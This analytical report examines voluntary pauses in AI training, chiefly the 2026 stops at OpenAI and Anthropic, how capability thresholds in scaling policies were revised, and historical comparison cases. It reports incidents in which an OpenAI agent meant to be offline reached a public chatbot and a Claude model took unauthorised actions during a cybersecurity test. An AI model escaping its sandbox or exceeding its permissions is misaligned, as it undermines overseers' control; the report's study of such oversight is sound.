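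OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen the sandboxes, test them for weaknesses and monitor more of its training. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after it had ended.

The largest planned RL run stayed on hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The company attributed its caution to both the attack and the possibility that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy defines as "Critical". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued.

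OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after saying the run was on hold. It announced the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), adding that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It has not published the date the hold began. If the large run stopped with the others in late July, the hold lasted about a month.

Like the invented pause of ten laboratories, this pause therefore had several lengths. Some projects that ran code resumed quickly, RL on models meant for release resumed after two weeks, and the largest run resumed after about twice as long. The main figure for this pause is two weeks, because after two weeks OpenAI resumed work it had publicly described as paused. The longer figure would be the right one for measuring how long the pause delayed the most powerful future models.

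No outsider had to approve the restart. OpenAI did tell the government it planned to delay Astra's release, which a White House official described as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But a delayed release is separate from a pause in training, since a company can keep training a model it has not released.

### A second stop within weeks

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and said it had again stopped training its most advanced models. It would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its controls and testing the system further (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

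The September stop was shorter than the summer one but broader in one respect. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for the risks of self-improving AI, said that "all inference" for the most capable models had stopped, so staff could not use them for other work either. OpenAI resumed RL and internal use on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training. It announced this on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

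The stop lasted between six and 11 days, depending on whether it began on the day of the incident or nearer the announcement. KSL dates the incident to 2 September, which would mean the stop could have lasted up to 29 days. Kahn's date is probably right, because it comes from an OpenAI report that said the incident had happened the previous weekend.

On 28 September, during this stop, OpenAI proposed a stricter test for future training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally these would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power companies make to show that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing its framework. It resumed training three days after the proposal.

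### Anthropic's summer stop

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July prompted the decision. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pauses affected only some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic said it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

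Product teams also paused work on new features, and Anthropic assigned some pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and set security criteria that each reassigned team had to meet. Nolan reports that the engineers began moving in April, so not all of this was a response to the July incidents.

Anthropic published neither a start date nor an end date for its pause. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI disclosed its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Within two weeks, Anthropic announced that it had paused training too. Without a start date, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had already stopped some training when it made the earlier statement.

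### Pretraining delayed until January

Amodei announced Anthropic's next restraint, the pretraining delay of at least six weeks, on 30 November. He said Anthropic wanted to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend. Anyone who steals the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run the model. Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. The extra time had already helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

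Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of one model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders of capability research, were now making the same move, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

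Outsiders can date the interruption of a training run more easily than the delay of one. When OpenAI stopped a run already under way, some computers fell idle or switched to other jobs. Anthropic postponed a run that had not begun, so the delay started on the day in November when it would otherwise have begun pretraining, and only people inside the company know that date. During the delay, Anthropic could continue reinforcement learning on models it had already pretrained.

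When StanislavKrym (2026) shared Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the pause was real. The reader suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would expose such a pretence. A third pointed out that Anthropic was moving researchers away from capability work. These transfers are better evidence of a real pause than the postponed date, because Anthropic would have little reason to make them if it only wanted to disguise its normal schedule. They show that Anthropic is spending more on safety, but they don't show whether it would have started pretraining in November.

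### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

On the same day, Amodei also announced that each time Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, which can then do the same. He said models could not yet do this without human help but might be able to soon.

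Suppose a company needs 90 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after. The company would build five models in about 174 days (90, 45, 22.5, 11.25 and 5.6). A 14-day wait between models would add four waits and raise the total to about 230 days.

The 14-day wait makes little difference at first, when a step takes 45 days. By the fifth generation, it is more than twice as long as the work. Without waits, the halving steps would total no more than 180 days, however many generations the company built. The wait means each further generation takes at least 14 days, which gives people some time to test a model before it changes its successor. Amodei made a similar argument, saying that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on the next one.

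Amodei recommended that the industry wait much longer, 60 to 90 days. In the example, a 60-day wait would stretch the five generations to 414 days. The Straits Times interpreted the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign that Anthropic was under pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

The example overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and when their training is complete. Still, the rule has a clearer end than the company's other pauses, since anyone who knows when training finished can count 14 days. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen the wait.

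### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July, eight days after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

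Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* credits two advocacy groups in particular, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. It calls the idea that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter a "conspiracy theory".

Some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to the training pauses. Nolan quotes a commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter. Roon also hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything.

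The order of events supports only part of this. OpenAI stopped some inference immediately after the attack, before the letter appeared. Its two-week RL pause began in late July, but the company has not said whether that was before or after the 28th. Anthropic's incidents also became public in late July. The accidents could have prompted both the letter and the pauses, especially since some signers also ran the companies. The letter did not ask either company to stop training immediately.

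The letter may have had more influence on what the companies disclosed and how they described it. OpenAI announced its two-week stop under the heading of "pacing model development", and Forlini noted that the phrase echoed the letter. Pachocki told reporters that laboratories and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pacing. Anthropic's pretraining delay fits the letter better than the summer stops do, because Amodei used the letter's language in the titles of two essays and no accident forced the company to act.

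### Can a company judge its own pause?

The table includes the earlier product delays, which did not stop any training, for comparison.

| Company and what it held back | Reason | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, full GPT-2, 2019 | Fear of misuse | 264 days | OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse |
| Amazon, police use of face recognition, 2020 | Protests over policing | Announced for a year, then extended without a date | No end date given |
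| Anthropic, release of first Claude, 2022 | Fear of an arms race | At least 6 months | A rival released ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, RL on models meant for release, 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks | New security rules, set by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run, 2026 | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | About a month | New security rules, set by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, training and internal use of its most capable models, 2026 | Unauthorised internet access | 6 to 11 days | New security rules, set by OpenAI |
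| Anthropic, some RL, 2026 | Two incidents | "Several weeks" | Stronger monitoring and sandboxes, set by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining its next model, 2026 | Higher safety standard | Ongoing, at least 6 weeks planned | Anthropic will decide in January or later |

The finished training pauses count as replacement by rules, since the companies resumed under new standing conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote these conditions themselves, while the bird flu researchers had to wait for governments to write theirs, which probably explains much of the difference in length. A company can strengthen its sandboxes in weeks if no other organisation has to agree that they are strong enough.

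Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight, welcomed the pauses as a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He told Nolan that companies also needed to use the time to add serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

The criticism came in early September, and OpenAI's next incident supported it. The company had announced its new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest run ten days later. The agent reached the public chatbot 23 days after the restart. OpenAI said the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls, and Kahn concluded that the earlier improvements had been insufficient.

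The same doubt applies to the restart on 1 October. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By then the company had been training its frontier models again for three weeks. OpenAI may not have been careless, since security testers often find flaws in systems their owners thought were safe. But an outside test before the restart might have found some of these flaws.

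Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. It agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check whether pretraining has stopped, which readers on LessWrong could not. Anthropic will still decide for itself in January whether its progress is good enough to start.

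A company can judge its own pause strictly enough. It knows its own systems better than anyone else, and OpenAI disclosed the September incident and stopped again within days, even though this made its August safeguards look inadequate. But a company can give the same explanation whether it resumes because doing so is safe or because it is impatient. Publishing the test for resuming in advance would help outsiders tell the difference. OpenAI did this in September, but only in general terms.

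### What the companies say it cost them

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the inference it covers, although the share varies widely between tasks.

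That monitoring could eventually cost more than the pause, because it continues for as long as the rule stays in force. If a company used the same amount of computing every day and monitoring added 20 per cent, the extra computing over 70 days would equal 14 days of normal use, the same amount as a 14-day stop. The comparison is rough, because computers that stop one kind of training can do other jobs, and a delay has drawbacks besides idle machines.

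Amodei writes that six weeks is a "very substantial" delay for Anthropic because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival were three months behind and kept working at the same speed, it would close almost half the gap during a full six-week stop at Anthropic. Anthropic has delayed only pretraining, so it should lose less than that at first, but later stages will eventually need the new model.

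The announcement did not obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. The shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, after falling below their initial price the week before. Many other things affect the price, so one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Amodei still rejects a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that the benefits are too great and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman has said that OpenAI would act alone for now, but he expects the whole field to need shared standards.

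In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training at roughly the same time, though they had not announced any agreement to do so. The overlap limited how much either could lose to the other. Anthropic's winter delay is riskier for the company. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI that helps to improve itself.

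## Do capability thresholds hold once a model reaches them?

When a model has reached a capability threshold, its developer has usually added safeguards and continued training. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2025, when they could no longer rule out that a new model would help people make biological weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI held back some training because its Astra model might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy, but OpenAI had already stopped because of an accident. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. By then it had withdrawn its original promise to stop training regardless of what its rivals did.

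### How a threshold works

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. The policy named an ability, such as giving people much more help with a catastrophic attack than they could get from search engines and textbooks, and described tests for it. It also described the safeguards a model with that ability would need, including security good enough to keep criminal hackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If a model came close to the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training it.

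A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic planned tests that would give a warning early. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. It planned to test a model each time effective compute had grown fourfold, and it aimed for tests that would give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability appears. Suppose the ability appears at 600 units and the warning at 100. A model that shows no warning at 99 units is next tested at 396, which triggers the warning before the model reaches 600.

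Anthropic would then pause training and investigate. If the test had been too sensitive, the company would write a better one and continue. If the danger was real, the company would not resume training until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior managers would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

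A pause with a fixed end date starts when people announce it and expires without further action, and anyone can easily check whether it ended early. Under a threshold, the developer decides both when the stop begins, by judging the tests, and when it ends, by judging the safeguards. If nobody acts, the threshold never takes effect and training continues. Anthropic partly corrected for this in October 2024 by committing to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well short of it.

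### Anthropic's promise to stop, 2023 to 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. It wrote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic would loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

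The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), still opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it greatly widened the exception. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

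The 2025 text also made a stop less likely. If the required safeguards were late, Anthropic could first use simpler interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable or stronger model until its security met the standard. Anthropic said such restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

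Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. It moves the strongest safeguards into the second group, and Anthropic says of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

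| Version | When Anthropic promised to stop or delay | How rivals affected the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Safeguards for the next level are not ready | Not at all, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Neither the required safeguards nor interim measures are ready | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
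| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot show that the risk is contained, or all its close competitors can show this and Anthropic's safeguards are weaker | The promise applies only in these two situations |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same two situations, with a note that Anthropic may pause in others | As in version 3.0 |

The text therefore confirms that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone regardless of what its rivals did. It would still pause alone if it were clearly ahead, but only until it lost that lead. It may seldom have such a lead, since Amodei has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but does not commit it to doing so.

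The original promise lasted 889 days and counts as a lapse. It lasted 392 days if the count stops at the wider exception of October 2024. In that time, Anthropic had not had to choose between stopping and breaking the promise because of any model.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

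Competition was behind much of this, although Anthropic was mostly anticipating it. Version 3.0 argues that if one developer paused while careless ones went ahead, the careless ones would set the pace, a situation it says "has not yet arisen". According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". During the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, the US and the Soviet Union each prepared to resume testing in case the other did. Anthropic similarly rewrote its promise before keeping it had put the company at a disadvantage to a rival.

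### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's versions

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in several areas of risk. OpenAI would not release a model that was still rated high after safeguards, and would not develop one further if it was still rated critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It keeps only two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework still commits OpenAI to halting further development of a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

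The same revision added a clause saying that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change that made testing for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary.

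The public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made one. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it sounds because small increases add up. Suppose a rival's badly protected model creates a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and every other company that lowers its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could truthfully say that its own share is small, but ten of them would double the risk. Anthropic's 2024 exception rests on the same reasoning, and Williams and Freund warn that it would tempt a company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot.

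Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In its February 2025 revision, Google presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Once OpenAI added its clause that April, all three companies had policies that took their rivals' actions into account. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and they worry that some will copy Anthropic's retreat without its new reporting.

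### What happened at each threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and stronger protection for the weights. They were ready when Anthropic released the model, so its policy did not require a pause, and Anthropic did not pause.

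OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and released it with extra monitoring and restrictions. OpenAI did not stop work either. Both cases are evidence that thresholds lead companies to build safeguards. Anthropic says the prospect of ASL-3 pushed it to develop better classifiers, which is plausible because its own rules would not have let it release the model without them.

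OpenAI's Astra model was a harder test of whether thresholds hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that the model might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious breach was false, they were expected to pause the activity. A significant number of projects stayed on hold until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

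However, OpenAI continued some work on Astra that met the new security standards. The April 2025 framework called for a broader halt, covering further development of a Critical model. The company could reply that its evidence was preliminary and that it had said only that Astra "may" be Critical. Anthropic's 2024 rule required a developer that could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold to act as though it had.

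It is also unclear how much the threshold contributed to the stop, because OpenAI had paused RL after the attack on Hugging Face, before its decision about Astra. The possible Critical rating probably helped prolong the hold on OpenAI's largest RL run.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the speed of AI progress. Version 2.2 estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, through more computing power (4.2 times), more efficient training (2.8 times) and later improvements to finished models (3 times). This growth compounds, so making two years of progress at that rate in one year would mean growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

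The July 2026 version still requires doubled progress but no longer fixes the normal rate at 35-fold. The doubling must also plausibly come largely from AI doing research or engineering. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. If AI tools sped up the work but other sources of progress declined, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. A doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed can meet the threshold.

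On 5 November the evaluation group METR published two assessments based on access to Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, as AP (2026) reported. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check either judgment. According to the first assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

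Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based the decision on its pace of progress and the models it expects to build, not on "what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

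Anthropic did not have to stop work when it reached this threshold. Its policy called for ambitious security projects, complete logs of AI development, tests of its models' alignment, and reports that outside experts would review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished one of these measures in October, an automated way of finding holes in its safeguards against biological weapons. The pretraining delay came 20 days after the filing. The two are probably connected, since Amodei announced the delay together with a wait before new models help build their successors. But the policy would have required a delay only in the two situations listed in its appendix.

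| Threshold | When | Response | Did work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and chemical weapons | May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | No |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | July 2025 | Extra monitoring and restrictions | No |
| OpenAI, Critical hacking ability (possible) | August 2026 | Tighter security and monitoring | Partly, and an accident had already stopped some of it |
| Anthropic, AI-accelerated research | November 2026 | Planned security, monitoring and reporting | Not at once, and the later delay was Anthropic's choice |

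### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's 2018 AI principles are an older written limit, and one the company could have crossed from the start. That year thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI. Google decided not to renew the contract and published the principles in June. They listed things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

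On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, after about six years and eight months. In a company blog post, James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, justified the change by saying that AI had become a general technology that billions of people used, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but do not rule out weapons.

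Google's 2018 pledge also lapsed. It had no end condition, and Google did not say the original wording had been a mistake. Instead, it mostly cited competition between countries. The pledge had also protected Google from its employees' anger, but that pressure was weaker by 2025, after large layoffs across the industry and a war in Ukraine that had made military technology more respectable. Google did not give this as a reason, but it may have made the decision easier.

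### Do developers loosen limits because they are close?

Critics suspect that developers weaken their limits once keeping them requires sacrifices. Critics of embryo research made a similar complaint about the 14-day rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some now consider any developer's safety promise worthless.

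The dates give them some support. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. Less than two months later, it released its first ASL-3 model, eight days after narrowing the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered employees with extensive access to the weights. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do all the work of a junior researcher, which was then a threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatically faster progress.

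Anthropic can argue that it wrote the early rules without knowing what later models would be like. In 2023 most language models could only chat. Anthropic described its first policy as "building the airplane while flying it" and predicted that its guesses about higher levels would change a lot. It also gave specific reasons for the changes. For example, it said it narrowed the security standard because the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and few employees could steal one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic never lowered the protections already in place.

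Some revisions were stricter, too. Anthropic added thresholds for AI research in 2024 and for helping state weapons programmes in 2025. In 2026 it began publishing regular risk reports and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers.

Not knowing what future models could do is a better explanation for Anthropic's changes to its tests than for the end of its promise to stop. A company can promise to wait until it is ready for future models without knowing what they will be able to do. Anthropic's first policy warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, so the company knew that a pause could be long. By 2026 it had learned mainly about politics and rivals. That information concerns the disadvantages of keeping the promise, and gives little evidence about whether the danger was smaller than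 Anthropic had thought.

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy about the change but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to maintain a promise nobody will keep. They also say the old policy gave a company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a costly stop. Nine months after removing most of the penalty for such a declaration, Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been reached. This may show that the new policy made the company more candid, or that the company was willing to be candid only once the penalty was smaller.

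An outside reviewer could help separate the two explanations by applying the old wording to each new model and publishing the result. If the old rules would have required a stop and the new ones do not, the revision changed the outcome, and the developer should be able to point to a finding that justified it. Honest mistakes should also make some early limits too loose and others too strict, so corrections should go both ways. Anthropic's corrections to its tests and reporting have gone in both directions, but its promise to stop has become weaker with each major rewrite.

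A developer could also agree to apply any looser rule only to models it has not yet begun to train, so it would gain nothing from loosening a rule just before a particular model reached the threshold. OpenAI said in August that it would update its framework to account for more capable models, and it may now have built a model at the Critical level. The update will be another test of whether thresholds hold, because it will show whether such a model still requires a halt.

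## What do the cases show together about length and causes of ending?

The median length was 369 days for finished voluntary pauses and 1,033 days when those still running are included. Funding pauses usually lasted longer, while the finished training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted only days or weeks. New rules ended more of these pauses than competition did, but competition was the main cause whenever people abandoned a pause before its end condition was met. With so few cases, leaving out one or two can change the median by more than a year.

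### The cases side by side

The main cause in the last column is a judgment about why each pause ended when it did. The funding pauses are grouped separately because the scientists did not choose them. The last group is for comparison and is not used in the estimates. It contains restraints on publication, products or promises; stops that were closer to laws; and the limit on mirror organisms.

| Case | Announced term | Length | Enforced by | Way of ending | Main cause |
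|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pauses** | | | | | |
| Soviet nuclear tests, March 1958 | None | About 6 months | Nobody | Lapse | Competition |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | None | 216 days | Peers, funders | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| Bird flu experiments, 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | Peers, funders | End condition judged met | Completed rules in some countries |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1985 | 5 months | 569 days | Nobody | Last extension ran out | Competition |
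| US, British and Soviet tests, November 1958 | 1 year (US offer) | 1,033 days | Rivals watching each other | Defection | Competition |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos, 2015 | None | At least 11 years | Peers, some laws | Ongoing | – |
| Cloned children, 1997 | 5 years | At least 29 years | Peers, some laws | Ongoing | – |
| US nuclear tests, 1992 | 9 months | At least 33 years | US law at first, then the government itself | Ongoing | – |
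| **Funding pauses** | | | | | |
| Virus research, 2014 | None | 1,159 days | Funder | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| Fetal tissue transplants, 1988 | None | 1,767 days | Funder | Replacement by rules | Change of president |
| New stem-cell lines, 2001 | None | 2,769 days | Funder | Replacement by rules | Change of president |
| Pathogen research, 2025 | 120 days for a new policy | At least 516 days | Funder | Ongoing | – |
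| **Training pauses at one company** | | | | | |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | None | 6 to 11 days | Itself | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | None | 2 weeks | Itself | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | None | Several weeks | Itself | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | A few weeks so far | Itself | Ongoing | – |
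| **Other restraints** | | | | | |
| Fission papers, 1939 | None | About 3 weeks | Peers | Lapse | Competition |
| Fission papers, 1940 | None | Almost 6 years | Journals | End condition judged met | End of the war |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 | – | About 7 months | City council | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| 14-day rule, 1979 | None | At least 47 years | Law, peers | Ongoing | – |
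| US funding of IVF research, 1980 | None | About 13 years | Funder, then Congress | Congress lifted it | Change of president |
| EU approvals of modified crops, 1999 | None | About 5 years | Member states | Replacement by rules | Completed rules |
| Ocean fertilisation, 2008 | None | At least 15 years | Governments | Ongoing | – |
| Google's promise on weapons, 2018 | None | 6 years 8 months | Itself | Lapse | Competition |
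| Full release of GPT-2, 2019 | 6 months until a review | 264 days | Itself | End condition judged met | New evidence |
| Amazon's face recognition for police, 2020 | 1 year | No end date given | Itself | – | – |
| First release of Claude, 2022 | None | At least 6 months | Itself | Lapse | Competition |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | None | 889 days | Itself | Lapse | Competition |
| OpenAI's promise of computing power, 2023 | 4 years | Runs until July 2027 | Itself | Disputed | – |
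| Mirror organisms, 2024 | None | About 2 years | Peers | Ongoing | – |

Five of the eight voluntary pauses had an announced term, and all five outlasted it. The joint test moratorium of 1958 lasted almost three times the one year the US had offered, and the bird flu pause lasted six times its announced 60 days. An announced term was therefore a poor guide to when a pause would end. However, people may have forgotten pauses that ended on schedule, because nobody had a reason to argue about them.

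### The survival estimate for voluntary pauses

Five of the eight voluntary pauses have ended. Their median of 369 days leaves out the three longest pauses on the list, which are still running. The Kaplan-Meier estimate includes them:

S(t) = product of (1 − endings / cases still running)

Each row below shows the end of one pause. All three ongoing pauses have already lasted more than 1,033 days, so they count as still running in every row.

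| Length when a pause ended | Cases still running just before | Estimated share that lasts longer |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 months | 8 | 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 |
| 216 days | 7 | 0.875 × (1 − 1/7) = 0.75 |
| 369 days | 6 | 0.75 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.625 |
| 569 days | 5 | 0.625 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.5 |
| 1,033 days | 4 | 0.5 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.375 |

The median is 1,033 days, when the share of pauses still in effect first falls below one half. The share then stays at 0.375 because no pause has ended after a longer time. Three pauses have not ended yet, but this doesn't mean that three in eight voluntary pauses last forever.

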